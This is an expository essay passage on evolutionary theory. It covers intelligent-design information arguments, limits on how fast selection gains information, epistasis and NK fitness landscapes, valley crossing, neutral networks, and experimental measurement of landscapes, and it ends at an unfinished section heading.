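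The biologist Thomas Schneider had a similar argument with Dembski over ev, a program that starts from random sequences and evolves the sites in a genome where a protein has to attach. In each generation the program counts the mistakes in every simulated organism, and the organisms with the fewest replace the rest. Dembski argued that Schneider had smuggled in the information by programming the count. Schneider (2001) replied that the environment does the same job in nature. A bacterium that can't make the protein for digesting a sugar will starve if that sugar is its only food. Dembski answered that if so, nature must be "chock-full of design". Schneider thinks this misuses the word "design". A cliff favours animals that can see where they are going, and geology is enough to explain the cliff.

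Felsenstein suggests that smooth landscapes may come from ordinary physics. When he moves a pebble in his garden, a few blades of grass shift, but the trees and fences stay where they are. If everything interacted strongly with everything else, a small change anywhere would alter the whole garden beyond recognition, and selection could achieve nothing. Häggström makes the more general point that similar causes tend to have similar effects. He notes, for example, that most single-letter mutations in humans have no detectable effect on fitness. Biologists explain this, without involving a designer, by the fact that most human DNA codes for nothing.

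In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) ask where a successful search gets its assistance. Dembski still held in January 2026 that a search only redistributes information that already existed, according to the show notes for the ID The Future podcast episode *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*. But as Wein (2002) observes in *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates*, all that is left of the objection is the old argument that someone must have fine-tuned the universe for life. That argument concerns why the laws of nature are as they are, and it gives no reason to doubt that selection works under those laws.

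The replies make the theorem irrelevant by showing that real landscapes aren't random, but they don't show that real landscapes are smooth enough for selection to climb very far. Häggström says that similarity between neighbours doesn't guarantee that selection will reach the highest peaks.

### How fast selection can gain information

If selection moves information from the environment into the genome, an example from Felsenstein shows how fast it can do so. It starts with a population in which the four DNA letters are equally common at one site in a gene. If C gives 10% higher fitness than the other letters, 99.9% of the population has it after 84 generations. Someone guessing the letter would have four equally likely options at the start and practically one at the end, which is a gain of 2 bits.

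These gains require many deaths. In Schneider's standard example, 32 simulated organisms die in each of 704 generations, and the population gains 4 bits in total, which works out to 5,632 deaths per bit.

In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura put the most information a population can gain through selection at one bit per generation, according to the physicist David MacKay, quoted in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). Kimura assumed that a generation is the time a population takes to double. If selection then removes half the population, the share of individuals with a particular gene variant can at most double. A variant that starts in one in eight individuals therefore needs at least three generations to spread to everyone, during which the population gains log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

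Worden derived a similar limit in 1995, but he measures information in the bodies and behaviour of a species. If half the members of a species have blue eyes and half have brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. His limit is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per couple. Two of the N must survive to keep the population steady, so couples with four offspring allow about one bit and couples with eight allow about two. The limit covers all traits together, so the brain gets only a share of it. At one bit per 20-year generation, two million years of human evolution would add at most 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. Worden concludes that the human brain contains very little new design information compared with what mammals already had. He admits that his proof isn't rigorous, and he applies the limit only to long-term averages,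 since a species can quickly recover an organ if its ancestors lost the use of it but kept the genes.

MacKay argued in 1999 that sex allows much faster gains. In his model, a genome has G positions, each in a good or a bad state, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. With a million positions, a random genome has about 500,000 good ones, give or take 500. Removing the less fit half of the population raises the average by about 400. If offspring were near-copies of a single parent, the survivors would soon be almost identical, and further progress would depend on new mutations. Sex restores much of the variation by mixing the parents' genes, so selection can make a similar gain in the next generation. MacKay found that populations with sex can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, compared with up to about one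 bit without it. For a human genome, which Worden takes to have about 10⁸ bits, that would be about 10,000 bits per generation.

Worden objects that fitness isn't a sum of independent contributions. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, so fitness should be at least a product of their effects. This objection is weaker than it looks, because MacKay's model uses fitness only to rank individuals, and multiplying positive factors gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. MacKay's result doesn't cover the more serious cases, where a single missing part makes all the others useless or a change that helps one genotype harms another.

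Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They compare the outcomes that a population is likely to reach with selection to those it would reach without it. The more selection changes the probabilities, the more information it has added. In one generation, this information can increase by at most

k × N × C,

where N is now the size of the population and C measures how much fitness varies within it. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on both parents. When selection is weak, C is roughly the variance of relative fitness divided by 1.39. A sexual population of 10,000 with a variance of 0.01 could therefore gain up to about 144 bits per generation, although this is a ceiling and the actual gain may be much smaller.

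Their result also explains why Kimura's and Worden's limits are so much stricter. Suppose one individual in 100 carries a useful mutation. By chance alone, the mutation would have a 1% probability of spreading to everyone. If only the carrier bred, selection would make this certain in a single generation and add log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits. But C would also be 6.6, so the gain would be only one bit per unit of C. Weak selection can gain up to N bits per unit, or 100 here. Strong selection is less efficient because much of its effect is to make the mutation spread faster, while the information gained depends only on whether it eventually spreads to everyone. Kimura and Worden left chance out of their models, so they in effect assumed the inefficient case.

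A high upper limit on what selection can gain doesn't mean that it will gain much. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, consider a genome of five million sites where changing any site alters the effect of changing every other. A population that starts from a random genotype can be expected to stop improving after about 17 beneficial mutations. Almost the whole sequence would still be random, but every further mutation would lower fitness, so counting two bits for each site that selection now preserves would credit the genome with 10 million bits.

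## The case that rugged fitness landscapes stop cumulative selection

Peck and Waxman's population stops improving after about 17 mutations because it has reached a local peak. Sewall Wright saw this difficulty in 1932. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) quotes his observation that on a rugged landscape "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but that valleys may separate it from countless higher ones. Wright saw the problem of evolution as explaining how a species could keep moving from lower peaks to higher ones.

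John Maynard Smith raised a related problem in 1970 by imagining a space of all possible proteins, in which neighbours differ by one amino acid. Selection can turn one working protein into another only if a chain of neighbours links them and every protein in the chain works, just as every step from HEAD to TAIL has to be a word. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, since each amino acid could change to any of 19 others. If fewer than one in 1,900 neighbours worked, most proteins would have no working neighbour. Maynard Smith was defending natural selection and thought that real proteins do form such chains, but his condition also shows how selection could fail.

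### Three kinds of epistasis

Local peaks arise from epistasis, which comes in three kinds. This table uses invented fitness values for two mutations at different sites, one changing a to A and the other changing b to B.

| Epistasis | ab | Ab | aB | AB | Effect of A without B, with B | Effect of B without A, with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | +0.1, +0.1 | +0.2, +0.2 |
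| Magnitude | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | +0.1, +0.4 | +0.2, +0.5 |
| Sign | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.1, +0.1 | +0.2, +0.4 |
| Reciprocal sign | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.1, +0.5 | −0.2, +0.4 |

*Magnitude epistasis* changes the size of a mutation's effect but not whether it helps or harms, so it blocks no routes. Sign epistasis blocks one of the two routes, because the population has to acquire B first. *Reciprocal sign epistasis*, in which each mutation is harmful alone but beneficial with the other, blocks both routes and makes ab a local peak.

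This can easily happen when a cell needs a moderate amount of something. In an example from *Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications*, one mutation makes a protein too active and another makes it not active enough. Each alone halves fitness, but together they cancel out and restore fitness.

Frank Poelwijk and colleagues proved in 2011 that a landscape with more than one peak must have reciprocal sign epistasis. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) outline the proof in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*. Of all the routes between two peaks, take the one whose lowest point is highest. The genotypes just before and just after that lowest point are both fitter than it, and they differ from each other at two sites. A fourth genotype also lies between them. If it were fitter than the lowest point, the route could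 go through it instead and not descend so far, which contradicts the choice of route. So both genotypes in the middle are less fit than both at the ends, as in the last row of the table. Saona and colleagues extend the result to show that a landscape with n peaks has at least n − 1 cases of reciprocal sign epistasis.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a third site can provide a detour. Suppose we add a site that can mutate from c to C to the last row of the table, and that with C present, ab has fitness 1.05, Ab 1.1 and AB 1.2. A population at ab can then acquire C, A and B in that order and lose C, and its fitness rises at every step from 1.0 to 1.3. Srivastava and colleagues report that a landscape with enough sites can have a single peak even though almost every pair of sites shows reciprocal sign epistasis, whatever the state of the other sites, so we can't tell whether a population will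 get stuck by counting blocked pairs.

### The NK model

In the 1980s Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues devised a model whose ruggedness can be adjusted. They called it the NK model, where N is the number of sites and K is the number of other sites that influence each site's contribution to fitness. Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, write L for the number of sites, which leaves N free for the size of the population. Each site has two states, and the landscape is built like this:

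1. Choose K partners for each site.
2. For each site, draw a random number between 0 and 1 for every possible combination of its own state and its partners' states. There are 2^(K+1) combinations.
3. To find a genotype's fitness, look up the number for each site's current combination and add them all up.

With K = 0, each site has a state that is better regardless of the other sites' states, so the landscape has a single peak. With K = 1, a mutation changes the contribution of its own site and of any site that has it as a partner, so it can raise one site's contribution while lowering another's. With only three sites and K = 1, Servajean and Bitbol found more than one peak in 46% of landscapes. When K is at its maximum, L − 1, every mutation replaces every contribution, so the landscape is completely random.

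We can calculate the number of peaks on such a landscape. A genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all L of its neighbours. These L + 1 fitness values are independent, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and the genotype is a peak with probability 1/(L + 1). There are 2^L genotypes, so the expected number of peaks is

2^L/(L + 1).

This is about 50,000 for 20 sites and about 10²⁸ for 100.

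For values of K in between, the number depends on which sites interact. It is easiest to calculate if the sites form separate groups of K + 1 and each site interacts with all the others in its group. A genotype is then a peak when every group is at a peak of its own, so the expected numbers for the groups multiply. For 12 sites, this gives:

| K | Groups | Expected number of peaks |
|---|---|---|
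| 0 | 12 groups of 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 groups of 2 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 4 groups of 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 groups of 4 | 33 |
| 5 | 2 groups of 6 | 84 |
| 11 | 1 group of 12 | 315 |

### How far a climb gets

An adaptive walk on a completely random landscape is short. Each step goes to a random fitter genotype, which typically cuts the fraction of genotypes that are fitter still by a factor of about 2.7. Once that fraction falls to about 1/L, the population probably has no fitter neighbour. A walk from a random genotype therefore takes about ln L steps, or 7 for a thousand sites and 14 for a million. Peck and Waxman's figure of 17 fits this rule, because their genome has 15 million neighbours and ln(15 million) is 16.5.

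If fitness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average height of a peak is (L + 1)/(L + 2), according to Srivastava and colleagues, which is also the average height of the best of L + 1 random draws. With L = 1,000 sites, selection would reach about the same fitness as drawing a thousand or so genotypes at random and keeping the best. On a landscape like this, cumulative selection has almost no advantage over single-step selection.

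But real landscapes aren't completely random, as Häggström pointed out, and moderate ruggedness is much less damaging. If 100 sites interact only in pairs, a third of the 50 pairs can be expected to have two peaks, and with a randomly chosen starting genotype, one pair in twelve starts stuck on the lower peak. The chance that no pair starts stuck is (11/12)⁵⁰, or 1.3%, so Wright's worry is correct here in that the highest peak is nearly always out of reach. But a random adaptive walk still brings five pairs in six to their best state, so selection makes most of the available progress.

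The number of peaks can also be a misleading guide to how hard a landscape is to cross. Srivastava and colleagues report that on completely random landscapes, high peaks often have accessible paths from distant genotypes of low fitness. NK landscapes with a small fixed K have fewer peaks, but the chance of an accessible path between distant genotypes falls to zero as the number of sites grows. This is because the few interactions that exist block the same steps whatever the rest of the genotype is, as the stuck pairs do in the example. Experiments have found that some real landscapes are "rugged yet navigable", as Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) put it in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*.

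### Flat landscapes

Selection can also fail without any local peaks to get stuck on. If one genotype is fitter than the rest and all the others are equally fit, there is no partial progress for selection to keep, just as a combination lock gives no sign that some of the digits are right if it only responds to the full combination.

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, show that making the target larger may not help. In their model, DNA sequences of length L perform some new function if they are close enough to an ideal sequence, and all others are equally useless. A random sequence differs from the ideal in three-quarters of its letters on average, because DNA has four letters. The time to find the target grows exponentially with L unless the target includes sequences that are this different, in which case it grows only as a power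 of L.

A random mutation is more likely to worsen a half-right sequence than to improve it. If 500 letters of a 1,000-letter sequence are wrong, 500 of its 3,000 possible mutations correct a letter, 1,500 spoil one, and the rest swap one wrong letter for another. Without selection, the sequence drifts away from the ideal until three-quarters of its letters are wrong. A target that includes every sequence at least half right contains only about one in 10⁶⁴ of all sequences. Bacteria have had fewer than 10¹⁴ generations since life began, even if they divided every 20 minutes. Roughly 10³⁰ bacteria are alive today, so even searching in parallel would fall far short. Chatterjee and colleagues add that recombination, which mixes the genes of different individuals, speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence length, L.

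They apply this result to rugged landscapes by treating everything below the target's level as flat, arguing that lower peaks would only slow the search. That is reasonable if the slopes mostly lead to dead ends. On a smooth landscape, though, the slopes guide the search, and flattening them removes the benefit of partial progress that cumulative selection depends on. The calculation therefore applies to functions that are useless until they are nearly complete, and biologists would have to check case by case which functions those are.

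Chatterjee and colleagues also suggest that gene duplication can solve this problem. Cells sometimes copy a whole gene by accident, and the spare copy can mutate while the original keeps working. If the gene is two mutations away from a new function, a spare copy of 1,000 letters has about a 1 in 4.5 million chance that its first two mutations are the right ones. Most copies mutate in other directions, but if the cell lineage keeps producing new ones, a few million attempts are enough. The search succeeds because each attempt starts from a gene that is already close to the new function and that selection has preserved for another reason.

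Li and colleagues describe an experiment that shows a limit to this. Researchers gave *E. coli* one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein and selected for a new colour. The bacteria with two copies built up more mutations but did not consistently evolve the colour faster, and often one copy stopped working before it could become useful. But the experiment started with a single duplication, so it didn't test the repeated supply of fresh copies that the theory requires.

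### Uphill paths that are too long to finish

A population might also have an uphill path to the peak and never reach the end of it. Three sites are enough to see how this could happen. Give the genotypes

000, 100, 110, 010, 011, 111, 101, 001

the fitness values 1 to 8 in that order. Each genotype is one mutation away from the next, so a population can climb through all eight. Yet 001, the only peak, is also one mutation away from 000. To add a fourth site, follow the same path with that site at 0, change it to 1, and then follow the path backwards. Every extra site doubles the number of genotypes on the path, so with L sites it takes 2^L − 1 steps. A greedy walk avoids this particular trap, because it goes from 000 straight to 001.

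Kaznatcheev showed in 2013, using a result from computer science, that a random adaptive walk can be extremely slow on some landscapes that have one peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis. The number of steps grows at least as fast as an exponential of the cube root of L, although an uphill path of at most L steps leads to the peak from every genotype. In 2019 he constructed single-peaked landscapes on which greedy walks are just as slow. Srivastava and colleagues report that on one of these, with only 120 sites, a population that completed one step every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak.

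Kaznatcheev also proved that finding even a local peak in the NK model with K = 2 is as hard as any problem in the class *polynomial local search*. The task in these problems is to find a candidate with no better neighbour, and it is easy to check whether any given candidate has a better neighbour. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all of these problems in a reasonable time. If they are right, no evolutionary process, with or without sex, can quickly reach a peak on every NK landscape. On some of these landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long.

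These are worst cases, and later work has narrowed down when they occur. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons, 2019) shows that if genes interact only in pairs and the network of interactions has no loops, no uphill path across L sites is longer than L(L + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 sites. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes a broader class of landscapes on which a random adaptive walk is fast but a greedy walk can take exponentially long. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, 2026) constructs a landscape of 4n + 1 sites with an uphill path of 10 × 2ⁿ − 9 steps. With 121 sites, this is about 10.7 billion steps, although a path of at most 362 steps leads to a peak from any starting point. Whether a population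 would take the long path depends on which mutations happen to arise.

Biology also gives reason to doubt that populations follow such long paths. In a population of a million, selection hardly affects the spread of mutations that change fitness by less than about one part in a million, because chance outweighs such small differences. If each of 10.7 billion steps raised fitness by even that much, fitness would multiply by a number with more than 4,600 digits. Most of the steps would therefore have to be too small for selection to favor them effectively. Srivastava and colleagues add that nobody knows whether landscapes like these exist in nature.

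A population on a very long climb keeps improving, so it is not stuck. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons suggest that such climbs could explain why evolution seems open-ended. Kaznatcheev points to a laboratory population of *E. coli* that was still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations in a constant environment, though he concedes that it could have been crossing small valleys between peaks.

### Crossing valleys

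All of this assumes that a population can only move uphill one mutation at a time, but real populations can change in other ways. In a small population, a harmful mutation can spread to every member by chance, a process called *genetic drift*. According to a standard formula that Servajean and Bitbol give, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% has about a 1 in 300 chance of taking over a population of 100, but only about a 1 in 24 billion chance in a population of 1,000.

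A large population can cross a fitness valley without the harmful first mutation spreading to every member. If a few individuals carry that mutation, one of their descendants may acquire the second before the lineage dies out. Biologists call this *stochastic tunnelling*. To find how often it happens, let N be the population size, μ the chance of each mutation per birth, δ the reduction in fitness from the first mutation alone, and s the advantage of having both.

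1. Each generation produces about Nμ new carriers of the first mutation.
2. Each carrier's lineage shrinks by a fraction δ per generation, so it includes about 1/δ individuals in total before it dies out.
3. Each of these has a chance μ of producing the second mutation.
4. An individual with both mutations has about a 2s chance of founding a lineage that takes over the population.

Multiplying these gives the rate of crossing per generation:

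rate ≈ 2Nμ²s/δ.

The formula applies when the first mutation is clearly harmful and the population is too large for that mutation to spread by drift. If the population can also acquire the mutations in the other order, that route adds a similar term.

In a population of 100 million with a mutation rate μ = 10⁻⁸, an intermediate disadvantage δ = 0.01 and a final advantage s = 0.05, the crossing rate is 10⁻⁷ per generation, so crossing takes about 10 million generations on average. That is over 1,000 years for bacteria that divide once an hour. A single mutation with the same 5% advantage would arise and start to spread within about 10 generations. The valley slows the improvement by a factor of δ/μ, or one million. A valley one mutation wider, with the same disadvantage, would take a million times longer again to cross. Populations can therefore be expected to cross narrow valleys, especially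 if a genome has thousands of them at once, but not wide ones.

The time needed to cross a fitness valley depends heavily on population size. With the same mutation rate and fitness values, a population of 100 would take about 300 million generations to cross by drift. A population of 1,000 is too large for drift and too small for tunnelling, and would need about a trillion. Drift can also make small populations lose gains they have already made. Servajean and Bitbol nevertheless found that on many rugged landscapes, populations of intermediate size reach the highest first peaks on average. Very large populations tend to take the biggest immediate gains and explore less.

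Sex helps a population climb to a peak, because recombination brings together good mutations that arose in different individuals. But it usually makes the peak harder to leave. An individual with both of the mutations needed to leave will mostly mate with individuals that have neither. If the two sites are on different chromosomes, half of the offspring will inherit one mutation without the other, which far outweighs a 5% advantage for the pair. The pair can spread only if the sites are so close together that recombination separates the mutations in fewer than about 5% of offspring.

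A change in the environment can remove the valley. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which peaks and ridges move when the temperature or drug concentration changes. A population stuck on a peak in one environment may be on a slope in another, and may have crossed the valley by the time the old conditions return. But the change is just as likely to leave it near a lower peak as a higher one, unless similar traits raise fitness in both environments.

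Progress can slow even when populations do cross fitness valleys. Srivastava and colleagues discuss a simulated landscape with many sites, in which a population moved from peak to peak by tunnelling. Each move took longer than the last, and fitness rose only with the logarithm of time. How much this matters in nature depends on how often populations need to cross valleys, since a mutation at a third site might offer a way round.

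## The case that many dimensions open a way around local peaks

Wright drew his landscape as a contour map, using two dimensions to represent every combination of genes an organism could have. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher thought this picture misleading. He suggested in a 1931 letter that true peaks should be very rare when there are many dimensions, because most places that look like peaks are saddles (Krug and Oros 2023, *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*).

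A *stationary point* is a place where the ground is level. It can be a summit, the bottom of a hollow, or a saddle such as a mountain pass, where the ground rises on either side and falls in front and behind. It is a peak only if the ground falls away along every dimension. Suppose the ground is equally likely to curve up or down along each of n dimensions, independently of the others. A stationary point is then a peak with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in four for two dimensions and one in 1,048,576 for 20. A population that looks stuck when we consider two genes could almost always climb by changing some other gene.

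Wright accepted part of this, replying that more dimensions do increase the chance of a continuously upward path from one point to another. *Dynamic Landscapes* (2012) credits Fisher with the stronger conclusion that a landscape with enormously many dimensions is more likely to have a single peak.

### Why peaks are commoner than the count suggests

The weak point in the count is its assumption that the dimensions are independent. Genotypes have no slopes, so the nearest equivalent is whether each possible mutation raises or lowers fitness. These comparisons all involve the same original genotype. On a completely random landscape, a genotype that is fitter than 19 of its neighbours is probably very fit, so its chance of also beating a twentieth is 20 in 21, rather than one in two. This is why a random landscape with 20 two-state sites has about 50,000 peaks on average, whereas assuming independence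 predicts one.

Adding sites makes any particular genotype less likely to be a peak, but the number of genotypes grows much faster than that probability falls, so the number of peaks still rises. Fisher was therefore right that a population at a randomly chosen genotype can nearly always find an uphill step, but Wright was also right that a population climbing towards the highest peak could stop at an enormous number of lower ones.

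### Detours and ridges

The theoretical biologist Michael Conrad later called a detour through other genes an *extra-dimensional bypass*. The third site that led round a valley in the previous section is the simplest case, and on a random landscape we can calculate how often such a bypass exists.

Suppose fitness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and AB is fitter than ab by 0.3, but the mutations A and B each lower fitness when they occur alone. A third site offers a detour if the population can acquire C, then A, then B, and then lose C. The three genotypes on the way, abC, AbC and ABC, must all have a fitness between those of ab and AB, which has probability 0.3³, and must rise in that order, which has probability 1/6, so the detour works with probability 0.45%. The population could also acquire B before A, and the chance that at least one of the two routes works is about 0.8%.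 With 20 extra sites, the chance of at least one such detour is 15%, and with 300 it is 92%. A population at ab might still not take the detour, because it would have many other fitter neighbours that lead elsewhere.

The evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets went further, arguing that with enough dimensions, separate peaks disappear because neutral ridges connect them. *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes* (2013) summarises this argument. His *holey landscape* is a level surface of genotypes that work, with holes where genotypes don't work.

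In the simplest version, each genotype works with probability P, independently of the rest, and has D neighbours. A population that arrives at a working genotype can expect about P × D others to move on to. If this number is above one, the paths keep branching and a large share of the working genotypes form a single connected network. If it is below one, the paths soon run out. The *percolation threshold*, at which the large network appears, is therefore about

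P = 1/D.

For a protein of 100 amino acids, the threshold is one in 1,900, the same as in Maynard Smith's condition. At twice the threshold, about 80% of working genotypes belong to the large network. At half the threshold, a working genotype belongs on average to a cluster of only two genotypes.

The threshold also limits how high in fitness the ridges can reach. On a completely random landscape with 1,000 two-state sites, the fittest 1 in 500 genotypes are mostly connected, but the fittest 1 in 2,000 lie in small, separate clusters. Adaptive walks on such a landscape stall at about the fitness where the ridges break up, so the ridges let a population move sideways without raising its fitness much. Because fitness doesn't change along a level ridge, selection also can't guide the population in either direction, as with the silent lock.

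Gavrilets's model has a testable consequence. *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes* points out that if ridges connect all the high peaks, the fittest genotypes should be spread throughout the space of genotypes instead of clustered.

### Many genotypes for one phenotype

A more specific reason to expect ridges is that many genotypes produce the same *phenotype*, or physical form. For example, RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, is a string of four kinds of letter (A, C, G and U) that folds because some letters pair with others further along. G pairs with C, A pairs with U, and G can also pair with U. One mutation can therefore change a G–C pair into G–U, and a second can change that into A–U, without ever breaking the pair. If fitness depends only on the folded shape, neither mutation changes fitness.

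In the 1990s Peter Schuster, Walter Fontana and their colleagues used computer models of folding to show that the sequences that fold into a common RNA shape form large connected sets. These sets, called *neutral networks*, extend across the whole space of genotypes, according to *Neutral networks of genotypes* (2010). Andreas Wagner has argued that they help evolution find new forms. A population can drift along a network while keeping the same RNA shape, and at each new position a different set of shapes is one mutation away.

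In *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022) tested whether such networks let populations avoid valleys, using computer models of how RNA folds, how proteins fold and how protein units fit together. They gave each phenotype a random fitness, chose one phenotype as the start and another as the fittest, and looked for a path between them along which fitness never fell. They then swapped phenotypes between randomly chosen genotypes until neighbours were no more alike than any other pair, and repeated the search.

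| Model | Path exists | Path exists after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| RNA of 12 letters | 97% | 38% |
| Proteins folded into a 5 × 5 square | 99.5% | 10% |
| Proteins folded into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube | 67% | 0% |
| Assemblies of two kinds of tile | 91% | 95% |

Shuffling changes neither the number of dimensions nor the number of genotypes per phenotype, so the paths in the RNA and protein models must depend heavily on similar genotypes having the same phenotype. The tiles are an exception because they form only 14 phenotypes, so most of them are close to any genotype even after shuffling. Paths also became rarer in all four models when Greenbury and colleagues allowed only some of the sites to mutate, so the number of dimensions matters too. But in two protein models that don't require a compact shape, a path existed in only about 1% of cases or fewer. Almost 98% of the sequences in those models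 have no single stable fold, and each fold has fewer than ten sequences on average.

Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, explain which dimensions help. They treat each neutral network as a single point, which is a peak if its phenotype is fitter than every other phenotype one mutation away. If there are E of these and fitness is random, the network is a peak with probability

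1/(E + 1).

This is the formula for a random landscape, with the number of different neighbouring phenotypes in place of the number of neighbouring genotypes. If a network has a thousand neighbouring genotypes but they fold into only two other shapes, it has a one in three chance of being a peak. Extra dimensions therefore lower the chance of a peak only if they add new neighbouring phenotypes.

Their approximate calculation also gives a minimum for E. With 10,000 phenotypes, a network needs about seven different neighbours on average for even a 10% chance that an uphill path leads to the fittest phenotype. Exceeding this minimum doesn't guarantee a path, and neither does having few peaks. *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis* (2026) describes simulated maps with thousands of dimensions and few local peaks where high fitness is still hard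 to reach.

### How often simulated populations reach the top

Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026), in *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, counted how many simulated populations reach the global peak. They used RNA sequences 12 letters long and compared the ten possible rules for which of the four letters can pair, including the natural one. For each rule, they created 200 landscapes by giving every shape a random fitness, then ran 1,000 adaptive walks of up to 1,000 steps on each landscape. Under the natural rule, over 80% of the walks reached the global peak on average, and two other rules did as well.

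Walks failed most often under rules that make several letters interchangeable. If two letters pair with the same partners, replacing one with the other can't change the shape, so each network has fewer different shapes next to it. Under the two rules with the most interchangeable letters, local peaks covered more than 3% of genotypes, compared with less than 1% under most of the other rules. We would expect this from the 1/(E + 1) formula.

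A success rate of 80% is impressive as an answer to Wright, but it is weak evidence of how much cumulative selection can achieve that random draws can't, because the targets are too large. On average, about 3% of genotypes have the fittest shape. When only 1% do, about 60% of walks reach that shape under the natural rule, but a thousand random draws from the same map would almost certainly include it. Longer molecules would make a fairer test, but Goldbach and colleagues kept to short ones because their method has to list every possible sequence.

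### Whether a route exists and whether a population takes it

For completely random landscapes, mathematicians have worked out when an uphill route exists. Suppose two genotypes differ at d sites and the second is fitter by β, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortest routes pass through d − 1 other genotypes, and by the same reasoning as for the bypass, one such route is uphill with probability β^(d−1)/(d − 1)!. The mutations can occur in d! orders, so the expected number of uphill routes is

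d × β^(d−1).

With 20 differences and a gain of 0.5, this is about 0.00004, while with a gain of 0.9 it is 2.7.

A longer route, on which some sites change more than once, is less likely to be uphill, but there are vastly more such routes. Krug and Oros explain that these longer routes create a sharp threshold. In long sequences, an uphill route almost certainly exists if the gain is above the threshold and almost certainly doesn't if it is below. The threshold is lower when each site has more possible letters. This table gives the threshold for a start that differs from the fittest genotype at every site, and the chance that such a start has an uphill route to the top. The figures for 4 and 20 letters rest partly on a conjecture that simulations support.

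| Letters per site | Gain needed | Chance of a route to the top |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 12% |
| 4 (as in DNA) | 0.51 | 49% |
| 20 (as in proteins) | 0.16 | 84% |

These chances are surprisingly high for the most rugged kind of landscape, but populations would hardly ever benefit. In a DNA sequence of 1,000 letters, an uphill route to the top that starts near the threshold has about 1,830 steps, while a random adaptive walk on the same landscape stops after about eight steps. A typical starting genotype has around 1,500 fitter neighbours, and their fitness doesn't show which of them lies on a route to the top.

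The average number of uphill routes can be large even when a route is unlikely to exist. Take the earlier example of 100 sites that interact only in pairs, and start from the genotype that differs from the best at every site. The average number of shortest uphill routes to the best genotype is about 10¹⁴³. Yet each pair has a one in three chance of blocking the way, so the chance that any route exists is (2/3)⁵⁰, or about one in 640 million. Steps in different pairs can come in any order, so the few landscapes that have a route have an enormous number of them, which raises the average. Adding dimensions multiplies the routes here, but it also adds pairs, any one of which can block every route.

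Other landscapes have many peaks that are easy to reach. Suppose 20 genes can each carry a mutation that adds one unit to an animal's size, and the best size is 10 units. Every genotype with exactly 10 of the 20 mutations is then a peak, so there are 184,756 peaks, or 18% of all genotypes. A population that starts with no mutations can reach any of these peaks by acquiring its 10 mutations in any order. The peaks are equally high, so it doesn't matter which one the population reaches.

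Krug and Oros show that something similar holds whenever each mutation helps less, or harms more, when more mutations are already present. By definition, removing any mutation from a genotype at a peak lowers its fitness. That mutation must help at least as much when fewer of the others are present, so a population acquiring the peak's mutations gains fitness at every step, in any order. If the mutations have unequal effects, the peaks can differ in height, and a population may still end on a lower one.

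In their review, Srivastava and colleagues use *reachability* for the probability that an adaptive walk arrives at a given genotype. They propose a measure based on where populations end up, because the number of peaks and similar measures of the fitness landscape's shape are poor guides to reachability.

Greenbury and colleagues also simulated evolution between pairs of RNA shapes found in nature. When fitness was assigned at random and mutation was frequent, about 30% of searches between shapes of 20 letters reached the target without a drop in fitness, but almost none did at 40 letters. They then based each shape's fitness on its resemblance to the target, as the weasel program does with phrases. At both lengths, every search that finished within the computing limit succeeded. Changing how fitness was assigned did not change the number of dimensions, so the improvement came from rewarding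 partial resemblance.

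## What measured fitness landscapes show about reachable peaks

In most of the simulations described so far, researchers chose the fitness values, and that choice strongly affected how often populations got stuck. Over the past twenty years, biologists have also measured small parts of real fitness landscapes, so they can check how often a climb on measured values ends at a low peak.

### Building every combination

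To find out whether a path is accessible, a biologist has to know the fitness of every genotype along it. She therefore picks a few sites and measures every combination of mutations at those sites, usually like this:

1. Synthesise DNA with every combination of letters at the chosen sites, and put each version into its own cells.
2. Sequence a sample of the mixture to count how common each version is.
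3. Let the cells compete, for example in a dose of antibiotic.
4. Sequence another sample and compare the counts.

If one version's share of the mixture grows fivefold while the share of the natural sequence, or *wild type*, doubles, the version has a relative fitness of 2.5.

The number of combinations limits what anyone can measure. Nine DNA letters have 262,144 versions, which is manageable. Twenty letters have about a trillion.

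### Orders of mutation that selection can follow

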